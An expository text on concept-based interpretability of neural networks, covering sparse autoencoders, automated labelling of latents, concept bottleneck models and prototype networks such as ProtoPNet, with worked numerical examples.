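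There are more latents than neurons because of superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons. If the number of latents equaled the number of neurons, some of these properties would have to be merged. The problem with having more latents is that they can be combined in many ways to rebuild the same vector.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 2) can be written as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), or as about 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71). The penalty is 4λ for the first description and 2.83λ for the second, so training favours the second, which has only one active latent. This preference rests on the assumption that any one photo or sentence shows only a few of the many properties the network can represent.

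*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that ACE, CRAFT and SAEs all approximate A by a product UW and differ only in their restrictions. In ACE, each row of U contains a single 1, which marks the segment's cluster. In CRAFT, U and W must both be non-negative. In an SAE, W may contain negative numbers, and an encoder computes each row of U, which has few non-zero entries. The encoder lets an SAE describe a new input in one step, while CRAFT has to solve a small optimisation problem each time.

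To see how a concept such as "complains about price" could emerge, suppose a researcher trains an SAE on activation vectors from a language model that processes hotel reviews. At first, latent 4,217 has a random direction and is active on an arbitrary mix of tokens. Phrases such as "not worth the money" and "far too much for a room this size" shift the activation vector in a similar direction. As long as no latent points that way, the reconstructed vectors lack this component, so the reconstruction error is high for all such phrases.

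If latent 4,217 happens to be slightly active on some of them, each training step turns its direction a little towards the missing component and adjusts the encoder's weights so that the latent activates more strongly on these phrases. Meanwhile, the penalty reduces the latent's activation wherever it does little to improve the rebuilt vector, until the latent is inactive on most other text.

After training, the researcher runs a large collection of reviews through both networks and sorts the tokens by how strongly they activate latent 4,217. The top 20 all come from complaints about price, so the researcher labels the latent "complains about price". The researcher then tests the label on phrases such as "the room cost 90 euros" and "excellent value". If these activate the latent just as strongly, "mentions price" is a better label.

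The procedure is the same for image networks, except that the researcher looks at pictures. Many recent image networks produce one activation vector per patch, so a latent's strengths also form a coarse map of where in the image it is active. Rocchi and colleagues report that SAEs have found many recurring patterns in DINOv2, a large image network, that people can interpret as concepts. However, they consider vision SAEs harder to assess than those for language models, because latents in a language model can often be linked directly to words, while someone usually has to supply the meaning of a latent in an image network. They therefore propose checking whether a few latents together can reproduce the directions of human-labelled concepts.

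### From a component to a label

Nobody can inspect thousands of latents by hand, so researchers have automated the naming as well. Network Dissection, a 2017 method designed for the channels of image networks, uses images in which people have outlined the regions that show each concept. According to Kůr and colleagues, the method uses these outlines to evaluate how well a channel matches a concept.

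The method scores the match between a channel and a concept by intersection over union. It marks the pixels where the channel is strongly active, then divides the area they share with the concept's regions by the total area that either covers. Suppose a channel is strongly active on 100,000 pixels across the collection, striped regions cover 150,000, and 60,000 belong to both. The total area is then 190,000 pixels, and the score is 60,000 / 190,000, or about 0.32. The method names the channel after the concept with the highest score, if that score is high enough.

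This gives a clear numerical test, but it can only produce labels from the annotated list. If a channel detects ski pants and the list contains only "trousers", the label will be too broad. Some newer methods have the same restriction. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) had to draw up lists of 21 concepts for handwritten digits and 49 for animals before they could link the channels of two small image networks to concepts.

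CLIP-Dissect doesn't need the outlines because it uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The method runs a set of unlabelled images through the network under study and records how active a channel is on each. CLIP then scores how well each image matches each word on a long list. The method labels the channel with the word whose scores vary across the images most like the channel's activations.

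Suppose a channel is active on a zebra and a striped shirt but not on a brown horse or a white wall. CLIP's scores for "animal" are high for the zebra and the horse, while its scores for "striped" are high for the zebra and the shirt, matching the channel's activity, so the label is "striped". Users can add words to the list of candidate labels. But the label depends on CLIP's errors, and because the comparison uses whole images, it doesn't directly show which part of an image activated the channel. The method works equally well for SAE latents, since it needs only one activation per image.

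For text, a language model can write the label. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. Separately, it received only this description and some text, and predicted the activation at each token. The description's score measures how well the predictions correlate with the true activations. If the true values for four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 6 and the predictions are 0, 1, 9 and 5, the correlation is 0.97.

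The same procedure can label SAE latents, and a model that accepts images can do the equivalent for pictures. The procedure's main advantage is that labels are not restricted to a list. But the passages with the highest activations may not be representative of the rest. A latent could be most active on complaints about price but also weakly active on every mention of a number. A label based only on the top passages would miss this, and the score would reflect this error only if the test included passages with weak activations.

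A good score also gives little reason to think the SAE found anything special. Rocchi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs with random directions can achieve similar scores, so a researcher who wants to show that training found meaningful latents should compare the latents' scores with those of a random baseline.

Researchers can also label a latent by the tokens it promotes. They multiply the latent's direction by the language model's output weights to see which tokens' logits rise most. The resulting label may differ from one based on the passages that activate the latent most, since a latent that is active on open brackets might promote closing ones.

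### Whether two runs find the same latents

Rocchi and colleagues report, based on earlier studies, that two SAE training runs with different random starting weights often find different units. Even small changes in the starting weights, the training schedule, the number of latents or the strength of the sparsity penalty can lead to very different sets of directions, although the rebuilt vectors are about equally accurate. This suggests that SAEs don't simply uncover units that already exist in the network.

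If the data consist of three crops with the activation vectors (2, 3, 4), (4, 3, 5) and (6, 6, 9), the directions for stripes and grass rebuild all three exactly, with the amounts (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2). But the directions (2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 5) also work, with the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both of these directions mix stripes with grass, but they need only four non-zero amounts instead of six. Selecting for the fewest non-zero amounts would therefore favour the mixed directions.

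Suppose the data also include a crop that shows only stripes, with the vector (2, 0, 1). The mixed list could produce this vector only by subtracting (2, 3, 4) from (4, 3, 5), and negative amounts are not allowed. Varied data can therefore rule out some false decompositions, but concepts that always occur together in the training data remain hard to separate with any method.

A latent from a single run is weak evidence that the network has a corresponding unit. It can still be a useful description, since there can be more than one useful way to divide the same network into features. A latent that appears in many runs is stronger evidence, although a bias in the method could produce the same mistake every time.

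### What a latent's strength should measure

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, argue that SAEs have a more basic problem, the lack of a theory explaining how their latents relate to human concepts. The linear representation hypothesis and superposition make it plausible to look for many directions, but they do not define what a latent's strength should equal. Without that definition, it is unclear why the encoder needs a ReLU, whether the sparsity penalty should apply to the strengths themselves, and how to tell whether a latent has captured a concept correctly.

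They propose a definition based on probabilities. In their model, hidden variables such as tense, sentiment and topic generate both a text and the token that follows it. A language model trained to predict the next token then has activation vectors of roughly this form:

z ≈ Mp + b.

Here p lists the log-probability of every possible value of every concept, given the text so far. M is a fixed matrix that mixes these log-probabilities, and b is a constant vector. The task is to recover each log-probability from the mixture without using labels.

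The result depends on three conditions. The possible next tokens must be varied enough, which Liu and colleagues consider easy to satisfy. The text must leave almost no doubt about the values of the concepts. The probabilities of the concepts must also not vary too much depending on which token comes next. The second condition is the most doubtful, because many short texts leave their tone or topic open. The proof also concerns the activation vector from which the model directly computes the next token's probabilities, while researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers.

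If the theory is correct, SAEs apply sparsity in the wrong place. A concept that is certainly present has a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, while a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of about −4.6. Zero would therefore mean that a concept is fully present, whereas in an SAE it means that a latent is inactive. Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) drops the ReLU from the encoder and converts the values back to approximate probabilities before applying the sparsity penalty. It also normalises the values to reduce overfitting.

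Liu and colleagues tested ConCA on language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For each of 27 concepts, they used pairs of texts that differ only in that concept and trained a classifier on labelled data to estimate the concept's log-probability. Features from the best version of ConCA correlated with these estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for SAE features. This is encouraging, but the test favours ConCA because the choice of log-probability as the target comes from the theory that guided ConCA's design.

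A more independent test used the features to train classifiers on 113 datasets with 4 to 128 examples each. ConCA was often better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better in nearly all settings on eight further datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for instance through translation or inserted letters. ConCA addresses a gap in the theory precisely, but the evidence that its features are closer to human concepts is still limited.

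### Directions that come with a word

Researchers can use a language model's vocabulary to find directions whose names are known from the start. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a method they call the Jacobian lens to compute one direction for each vocabulary token at each layer, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

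For a given layer, they measured how a slight change in the activation vector changes the final layer's vectors at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over token positions and a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix J. The direction for a token such as "spider" is

v = wJ,

where w is the list of output weights that the model uses to compute the token's logit. A step along v therefore tends to raise the logit of "spider" now or later in the text. The averaging matters because the gradient for a single prompt would also reflect how that particular prompt uses the concept. To describe an activation vector, the researcher ranks all the tokens by their scores and looks at the top few.

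The top tokens often name something that appears in neither the input nor the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a model that was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" was among the top tokens partway through the network, and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an equivalent "ant" component, the answer changed to 6.

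Gurnee and colleagues then compared the word directions with the rest of a concept's representation. They obtained a vector for a concept from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. A combination of 16 word directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical concept vector. They scaled this combination and the remainder to the same size and used each to change which member of a category the model named. The combination brought the new answer into the top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Pure word directions did so in 88 per cent.

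At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 word directions were more active than random directions, and they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Only a small share of SAE latents aligned with these directions, and the rest mostly represented syntax and similar low-level information. An SAE and the Jacobian lens therefore describe largely different parts of the network, and a list of the words a model is likely to use later leaves out most of what its activations contain.

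The omitted part can also affect the output. Anthropic describes a test in which researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" component with "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone relying on the word directions alone would have wrongly expected the continuation to be in French.

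The method ties each direction to a single token, so even an easily named concept such as "prompt injection", a hidden instruction meant to manipulate a model, appears as two separate words. The ranking does not show how the concepts relate to one another. Gurnee and colleagues found the results mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers and sometimes hard to explain in later ones. They could not tell whether these cases reflected noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content they had failed to recognise.

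## Networks that must decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts the values of a list of named concepts and computes its answer only from those predictions. The explanation is therefore part of the computation, whereas a correct label on a latent does not show that a network's output depends on that latent. A user who notices a wrong concept value in a CBM can correct it and see the resulting answer.

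Early systems for recognising faces and animals based their decisions on named attributes, but ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. In the paper's example, a radiologist grading knee arthritis with a model's help may want to know whether the model detected a bone spur, and which grade it would give if it had not.

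### Two predictors and three ways to train them

A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor g turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept, and the label predictor f computes the answer ŷ from those numbers:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

Here g stands for all the layers from the input up to the concepts, whereas in the formulas for TCAV it stood for the upper layers of an ordinary network. To build a CBM, Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to k neurons and train each neuron to match one concept. Each training example must include the right answer y and a label for every concept, c₁ to cₖ. Once the model is in use, it takes only the input.

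Joint training adjusts f and g together. It minimises the sum, over all training examples, of

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ[L₁(g₁(x), c₁) + … + Lₖ(gₖ(x), cₖ)].

The first term measures the error in the answer, and the terms in brackets measure the errors in the concepts. The constant λ sets the weight of the concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and training no longer pushes the neurons in that layer to match the concepts they are named after.

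Sequential training first trains g on the concept labels, then trains f on the values that g predicts. If g often misses bone spurs, f can learn to give that value less weight. Independent training trains g in the same way but trains f on the true concept labels, so f receives g's mistaken values only when the model is in use. This makes f less suited to g's errors but better suited to true values that a user supplies later.

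None of these methods ensures that a neuron carries information only about its own concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that CBMs do not impose a true bottleneck because of this leakage.

### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the 11,788 photos in CUB, which cover 200 bird species. They used ten concepts for the knees, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which radiologists use to assign the grade, and 112 attributes for the birds, such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee error in the table is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

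| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grade | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase the error in grading knees, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. In identifying bird species, it raised the error by 2 to 7 percentage points. This difference is plausible because radiologists define the knee grade through roughly the same concepts, while the 112 bird attributes may leave out details that separate two similar species.

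The CBMs also predicted the concepts more accurately than probes on an ordinary network, getting about 3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong compared with about 9 per cent for the probes. Builders who know in advance which concepts matter therefore have good reason to train a network to predict them instead of probing for them afterwards.

In another test, the team pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63 per cent of the test photos and the joint CBM 48 per cent. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute such as black wings appears against many backgrounds during training and becomes less tied to any one. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to give this protection.

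### Correcting a concept

Suppose a CBM for birds has a linear label predictor, which adds up the concept values after multiplying each by a weight. For one photo, g gives 0.1 for "striped chest", 0.6 for "reddish cap" and 0.9 for "cone-shaped beak". The weights for the song sparrow are 3, −1 and 1, and those for the chipping sparrow are −2, 2 and 1. The scores are

song sparrow: 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.6

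chipping sparrow: −2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.9.

The model's answer is "chipping sparrow". A birdwatcher looks at the photo, sees chest stripes that the model missed, and sets the value for that concept to 1. The song sparrow's score rises to 3.3 and the chipping sparrow's falls to 0.1, so the answer changes to "song sparrow". Changing a concept's value by hand is called an intervention.

When f is linear, the products of weight and value add up to the score, so they also explain the original answer. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) shows these products as bar charts. For a photo of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes most to the score for the right answer, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raises that score.

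An intervention changes a value inside the model, so its effect on the prediction is not evidence about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not improve the knee.

The team measured the benefit of interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the labels from the dataset. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, as its training would suggest. A joint model with a very small λ became slightly worse after corrections, because its neurons did not match their concepts well enough for f to use the true values correctly. Corrections also helped less when f was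 linear than when it was a small network, and the team could not explain why.

On the birds, the error fell substantially only after corrections to several groups of attributes. The simulation also made the generous assumptions that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. The second assumption arose because the team had given each species the attributes that most of its photos showed. No experts corrected the models in these experiments, so the gains show what accurate corrections could achieve rather than what a busy radiologist would achieve in practice.

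Experts' time is limited, so it matters which concept they check first. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), a learned policy chooses the next concept to ask about. One of its datasets has chest X-rays with 13 attributes, some of which a non-expert can recognise, such as a fracture, while others require a radiologist.

### Concepts without labels for every example

The original method requires a label for every concept in every training example, and few datasets have them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead convert a network that someone has already trained. They learn a CAV for each concept, using 50 pairs of images that can come from another dataset. The value of a concept with the CAV v for an activation vector z is

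(z · v) / ‖v‖².

A sparse linear classifier then predicts the answer from these concept values. "Post hoc" here refers to converting an existing network into this classifier, which is a new model and may disagree with the original.

The results depended heavily on the list of concepts. For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. A model using eight concepts that dermatologists use scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second collection of skin images, the scores were 0.736 and 0.821, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the two models perform equally well there. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in a hundred classes, using 170 general concepts reduced accuracy from 70 to 52 per cent.

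CLIP places images and text in the same space, so the vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept's direction without any example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 527 concepts for the CIFAR-100 classes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and accuracy rose to 60 per cent. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-white veil on some melanomas.

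To close the remaining gap, they added a second predictor that works directly from the activation vector and corrects the concept-based score. This raised accuracy to 69 per cent, but it also let information bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already objected to such side channels. If a user sets "striped" to zero, the side channel may still contain information about the stripes, so the new answer no longer shows what the model would compute without them.

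Language models can supply the list of concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 write candidate concepts and used CLIP to match them to images. Across 11 datasets, its models were 11.7 per cent more accurate than ordinary linear probes when each class had one training example, and about as accurate with more examples. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* extended this approach to networks other than CLIP by training each concept neuron so that its values across many images follow CLIP's scores for how well those images match the concept's name.

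These methods don't require anyone to label images, but the language model may propose concepts that no photo can show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the proposals for skin lesions.

A concept list may also be too short for the task. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a model cannot tell a T-shirt from a pullover if its only information is that the garment is a top. Their method lets the builder specify which concepts may affect one another and which may affect each class. Correcting "clothes" can then also change "tops", and so change the predicted class. An optional side channel supplies missing information, and training limits its influence so that predictions still depend mostly on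 the concepts.

Concept embedding models, a design from 2022, give each concept a vector instead of a single number. The model computes one vector for the concept's presence and another for its absence, then averages them, weighted by the concept's probability. If the vectors for "striped" are (2, 1) and (0, 3) and the probability is 0.75, f receives 0.75 × (2, 1) + 0.25 × (0, 3) = (1.5, 1.5). If a user sees the stripes and sets the probability to 1, f receives (2, 1). The vector can encode the kind of stripes as well as their presence, which helps accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. But the name "striped" then describes only part of what f receives. Kalampalikis and colleagues cite work suggesting that leakage is inherent in such models.

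### Bottlenecks in language models

A bottleneck for reviews might contain the concepts "complains about price" and "praises the staff", from which the network computes the rating. One early design, the Text Bottleneck Model, uses GPT-4 to judge every concept in every text. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues calculate in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) that this would take more than 266 million queries for one dataset with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts.

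They use ChatGPT only to propose concepts for each class. A smaller model then converts each text and concept name into a vector, and the similarity between the two vectors serves as the text's label for that concept. They train a language model and a layer of concept neurons to reproduce these labels. They set negative neuron values to zero, because it is unclear whether a negative value for "friendly staff" means unfriendly staff or no mention of staff. A sparse linear layer computes the class from the concept neurons.

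On four datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, these models were 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that the team trained for the same tasks. With corrected concept labels, their accuracy was within 0.6 points of RoBERTa's.

However, the correction uses each text's correct class to set a concept's label to zero in every text outside the class for which ChatGPT proposed the concept. If "complains about price" belongs to the negative class, its label is zero in a positive review that calls the hotel "overpriced but lovely". The neuron can therefore learn to detect negative reviews in general, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that a few concepts are enough. De Santis and colleagues found this problem in an image CBM that labelled concepts only within their assigned classes. With one or two concepts per decision, the CBM nearly matched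 an ordinary network's accuracy, even when random words replaced the concept names.

Sun and colleagues also added concept neurons to models that generate text. They report that these models performed as well as standard ones, and that a chatbot built this way could detect toxic requests and let users control its replies. Generation is a much harder test for a bottleneck than classification, because the next word depends on grammar and all the preceding text, which no short list of concepts can cover. A few concepts may be enough to predict a review's rating.

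*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many bottlenecks for text have a single concept stage near the output and proposes concept variables at successive layers instead.

### Bottlenecks built from discovered features

People and language models choose concepts without knowing what a network can learn from the data. De Santis and colleagues therefore take the concepts from a trained image network. Their Mechanistic CBM, or M-CBM, starts with an SAE on the network's activations and removes latents that are rarely active, as long as this hardly affects the network's predictions. GPT-4.1 then compares ten images that strongly activate a latent with ten that do not and proposes a name, which must not be the name of a class.

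Because the latents' names might be wrong, De Santis and colleagues train a new layer of concept neurons instead of using the latents directly as the bottleneck. GPT-4.1 provides the training labels by checking about a thousand images for each named concept. A sparse linear classifier then computes the answer from these neurons. For ImageNet, this produced 2,648 concepts at about 16 cents each, or some $420 in total.

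Comparing the accuracy of CBMs is misleading unless they use similar numbers of concepts. With enough concept values, a linear classifier can reconstruct most of the original activation vector, whatever the concepts are named, and so match the ordinary network's accuracy. De Santis and colleagues therefore introduced the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). For one image and one class, they multiply each concept's value by its weight and take the absolute value. They then count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total. If the products are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three make up 90 per cent and the first four 96 per cent, so the count is four. The NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes.

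An older measure counts the non-zero weights per class, which penalises varied classes. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes photos of peeled fruit and of plants in a field, so it needs concepts for both, although any one photo needs only some of them. The NCC does not penalise a class for this variety.

The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
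|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

M-CBM was 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks, while the label-free CBM was 14 to 19 points less accurate. The best of the other CBMs in the comparison, which used an object detector to label its concepts, reached 69.1 per cent on the birds. These results support the idea that concepts from the network itself are more useful for the task than concepts from a general list.

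A user could correct such a model by changing a concept's value. For one misclassified skin lesion, the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" led to a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, and setting its value to zero corrected the diagnosis. But only the last step of an M-CBM is easy to inspect. The network that detects the nests is as opaque as before, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that it could rely on a coincidental cue.

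Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, combined the two approaches for a different purpose, steering. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP's image network and gave each latent two scores. The interpretability score is CLIP-Dissect's measure of how well the latent matches its best-fitting name. To score steerability, they set the latent to a high value and asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, what a blank white picture showed. The score is how close LLaVA's one-word answer was to the latent's name.

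Only 19 per cent of the latents scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, and 36 per cent scored below average on both. The 19 per cent figure depends partly on using the average as the dividing line. A clear name was a poor guide to whether a latent could be used to steer the model. Of the latents with above-average interpretability, 49 per cent were also above average in steerability, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

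The SAE also lacked many concepts that a user might want. It covered 96 per cent of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 73 per cent of a longer list written for ImageNet, the SAE's training dataset. The team's concept bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE) keeps the 30,000 latents with the best combined scores and adds neurons for the missing concepts. The team trains these neurons to follow CLIP's scores for the concepts' names, to help rebuild the activation vector, and to make the concepts recognisable in the rebuilt vector.

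CB-SAE raised interpretability by 32.1 per cent and steerability by 14.5 per cent on average across three models, though steerability rose by only about 2 per cent for an image generator. Much of the gain comes from discarding weak latents. In the LLaVA test, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244, but the retained latents alone scored 0.238. The new neurons scored 0.323 on interpretability but were slightly less steerable than the retained latents. The test is biased towards these neurons because CLIP supplied their training targets and a larger version of CLIP supplied the interpretability score. CB-SAE is not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense, since the rebuilt vector still depends on thousands of latents that the user did not choose.

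### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues extend their comparison of discovery methods to CBMs. Like an SAE, a CBM has a list of directions in activation space and gives each input a non-negative amount of each. The vectors that can be made by adding such amounts form a cone. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cone contains (3, 1), which is 2 × (1, 0) + (1, 1). It does not contain (0, 1), which would require a negative amount of (1, 0). In their view, a CBM uses human labels to select its cone, while an SAE selects one that can rebuild each input's activations from a few directions.

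The comparison fits some CBMs less well than others. M-CBM's classifier, for instance, accepts negative concept values. Another difference is that CBM directions are used to detect concepts, while SAE directions are used to rebuild activation vectors. The directions suited to these two tasks can differ, as in the example of cats and happiness.

Rocchi and colleagues used this framework for their proposed check of SAEs against human-labelled concepts. They measured how much of a CBM's directions lay within the SAE's cone, and how well the strengths of the SAE's latents predicted the CBM's concept values. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a trained SAE covered only 17 per cent of the CBM's directions by their measure, while an SAE with random directions covered 87 per cent, because random directions spread out so widely that their cone contains almost any direction. But the trained SAE explained 71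 per cent of the variation in the concept values, and the random one only 32 per cent. An SAE's cone can therefore contain the direction for "striped" even though no latent, or small group of latents, is active on striped things.

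## Networks that decide by comparison with typical examples

A concept bottleneck model can base its decisions only on named concepts, but people often recognise things by their resemblance to earlier cases, without naming what the cases have in common. A radiologist, for example, compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that works similarly, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet). It compares parts of a photo with parts of training photos and computes the class from the similarities. Training requires the class of each photo, but no labels for concepts or body parts.

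The main argument for such networks is that they need no second model to explain them. Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched a network exactly would be identical to the network. ProtoPNet computes its class scores from the same similarities it shows the user. A heat map can mark the head of a bird, but ProtoPNet also shows the training example that the head resembles.

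This argument applies only to the comparison and the steps after it. An ordinary convolutional network still computes the vectors, and two image parts with similar vectors may not look alike to a person.

### Typical examples as a summary of data

Prototypes can also summarise a dataset without any neural network. A few typical examples give a quick impression of a large collection, but they leave out the exceptions. MMD-critic, which Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo published in 2016, therefore selects both prototypes and "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly.

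The method needs a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two examples are, with 1 for identical examples and values near 0 for very different ones. For n examples x and m prototypes z, it computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The three terms are the average similarity between examples, twice the average similarity between an example and a prototype, and the average similarity between prototypes. The result is small when the prototypes resemble many examples but not one another. MMD-critic adds one prototype at a time, choosing the example that lowers the result most.

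Suppose a collection has three photos of brown dogs and one of a white dog. Two different brown dogs have a similarity of 0.9, and a brown dog and the white dog have a similarity of 0.1. If the only prototype is a brown dog, MMD² is 0.625 − 1.45 + 1 = 0.175. If it is the white dog, MMD² is 0.625 − 0.65 + 1 = 0.975. The method chooses a brown dog because that gives the lower MMD².

To find criticisms, it computes for each remaining example

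w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ),

which is the example's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A value far from zero, in either direction, means that the prototypes misrepresent the data around that example. The white dog's value is 0.325 − 0.1 = 0.225, while each remaining brown dog has 0.725 − 0.9 = −0.175. The white dog therefore becomes the criticism. When the method selects several criticisms, an extra term favours ones that differ from each other.

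### How ProtoPNet scores a photo

MMD-critic uses a similarity measure chosen in advance, while ProtoPNet learns one that separates the classes. The lower part of ProtoPNet is an ordinary image network, such as VGG or ResNet, without the final classification layer, followed by two small extra layers. For a 224 by 224 pixel photo, the output is a 7 by 7 grid of patch vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 entries.

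A prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch vector. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² to all 49 patch vectors by adding up the squared differences between their entries. It converts each distance into a similarity:

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a patch vector identical to the prototype scores 9.21. The score approaches zero as the distance grows. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, a step called max pooling. This score measures how strongly the typical part appears somewhere in the photo.

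A final linear layer computes the class scores. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose there are only two species, the clay-coloured sparrow and Brewer's sparrow, with one head prototype each. In a photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the closest patch has a d² of 0.02 to its own species' prototype and 0.3 to the other. The similarities are 3.93 and 1.47, close to the 3.954 and 1.447 in an example from the paper. The class scores are

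clay-coloured sparrow: 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.47 ≈ 3.2

Brewer's sparrow: 1.47 − 0.5 × 3.93 ≈ −0.5.

The method shows where the match is by enlarging the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photo and drawing a rectangle around the top 5 per cent of pixels. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the user sees the bird's head next to a typical head (similarity 6.499) and its wing next to a typical wing (4.392).

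### Training and projection

Training begins by adjusting the image network and the prototypes while the final weights stay fixed. It minimises

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two costs. The cluster cost is the squared distance between a training photo's closest patch and the closest prototype of its own class, averaged over all photos. The separation cost is minus the same quantity for prototypes of other classes. If the sparrow above were a training photo, it would contribute 0.02 to the cluster cost and −0.3 to the separation cost. Minimising both pulls patches towards a prototype of the right class and pushes them away from those of the wrong classes.

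Before projection, a prototype is a point in activation space that may not match any real photo. Projection replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from the training photos of its class, so the user can look at the exact patch whose vector the network uses. Explanations based on the photos that most strongly activate a neuron or latent don't allow this, because those photos play no part in the computation.

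Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that it doesn't for certain photos that the network already classifies correctly. The proof assumes that

- every class has the same number of prototypes;
- each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others;
- the patch closest to a prototype before projection is still the closest afterwards;
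- each prototype moves only a little compared with its distance from that patch, and the prototypes of the right class were fairly close to it already.

A constant δ between 0 and 1 sets how far the prototypes may move. Within that limit, projection lowers the correct class's score by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class, and raises any other class's score by at most the same amount. Projection cannot change the network's prediction if the top two scores differ by at least twice this bound.

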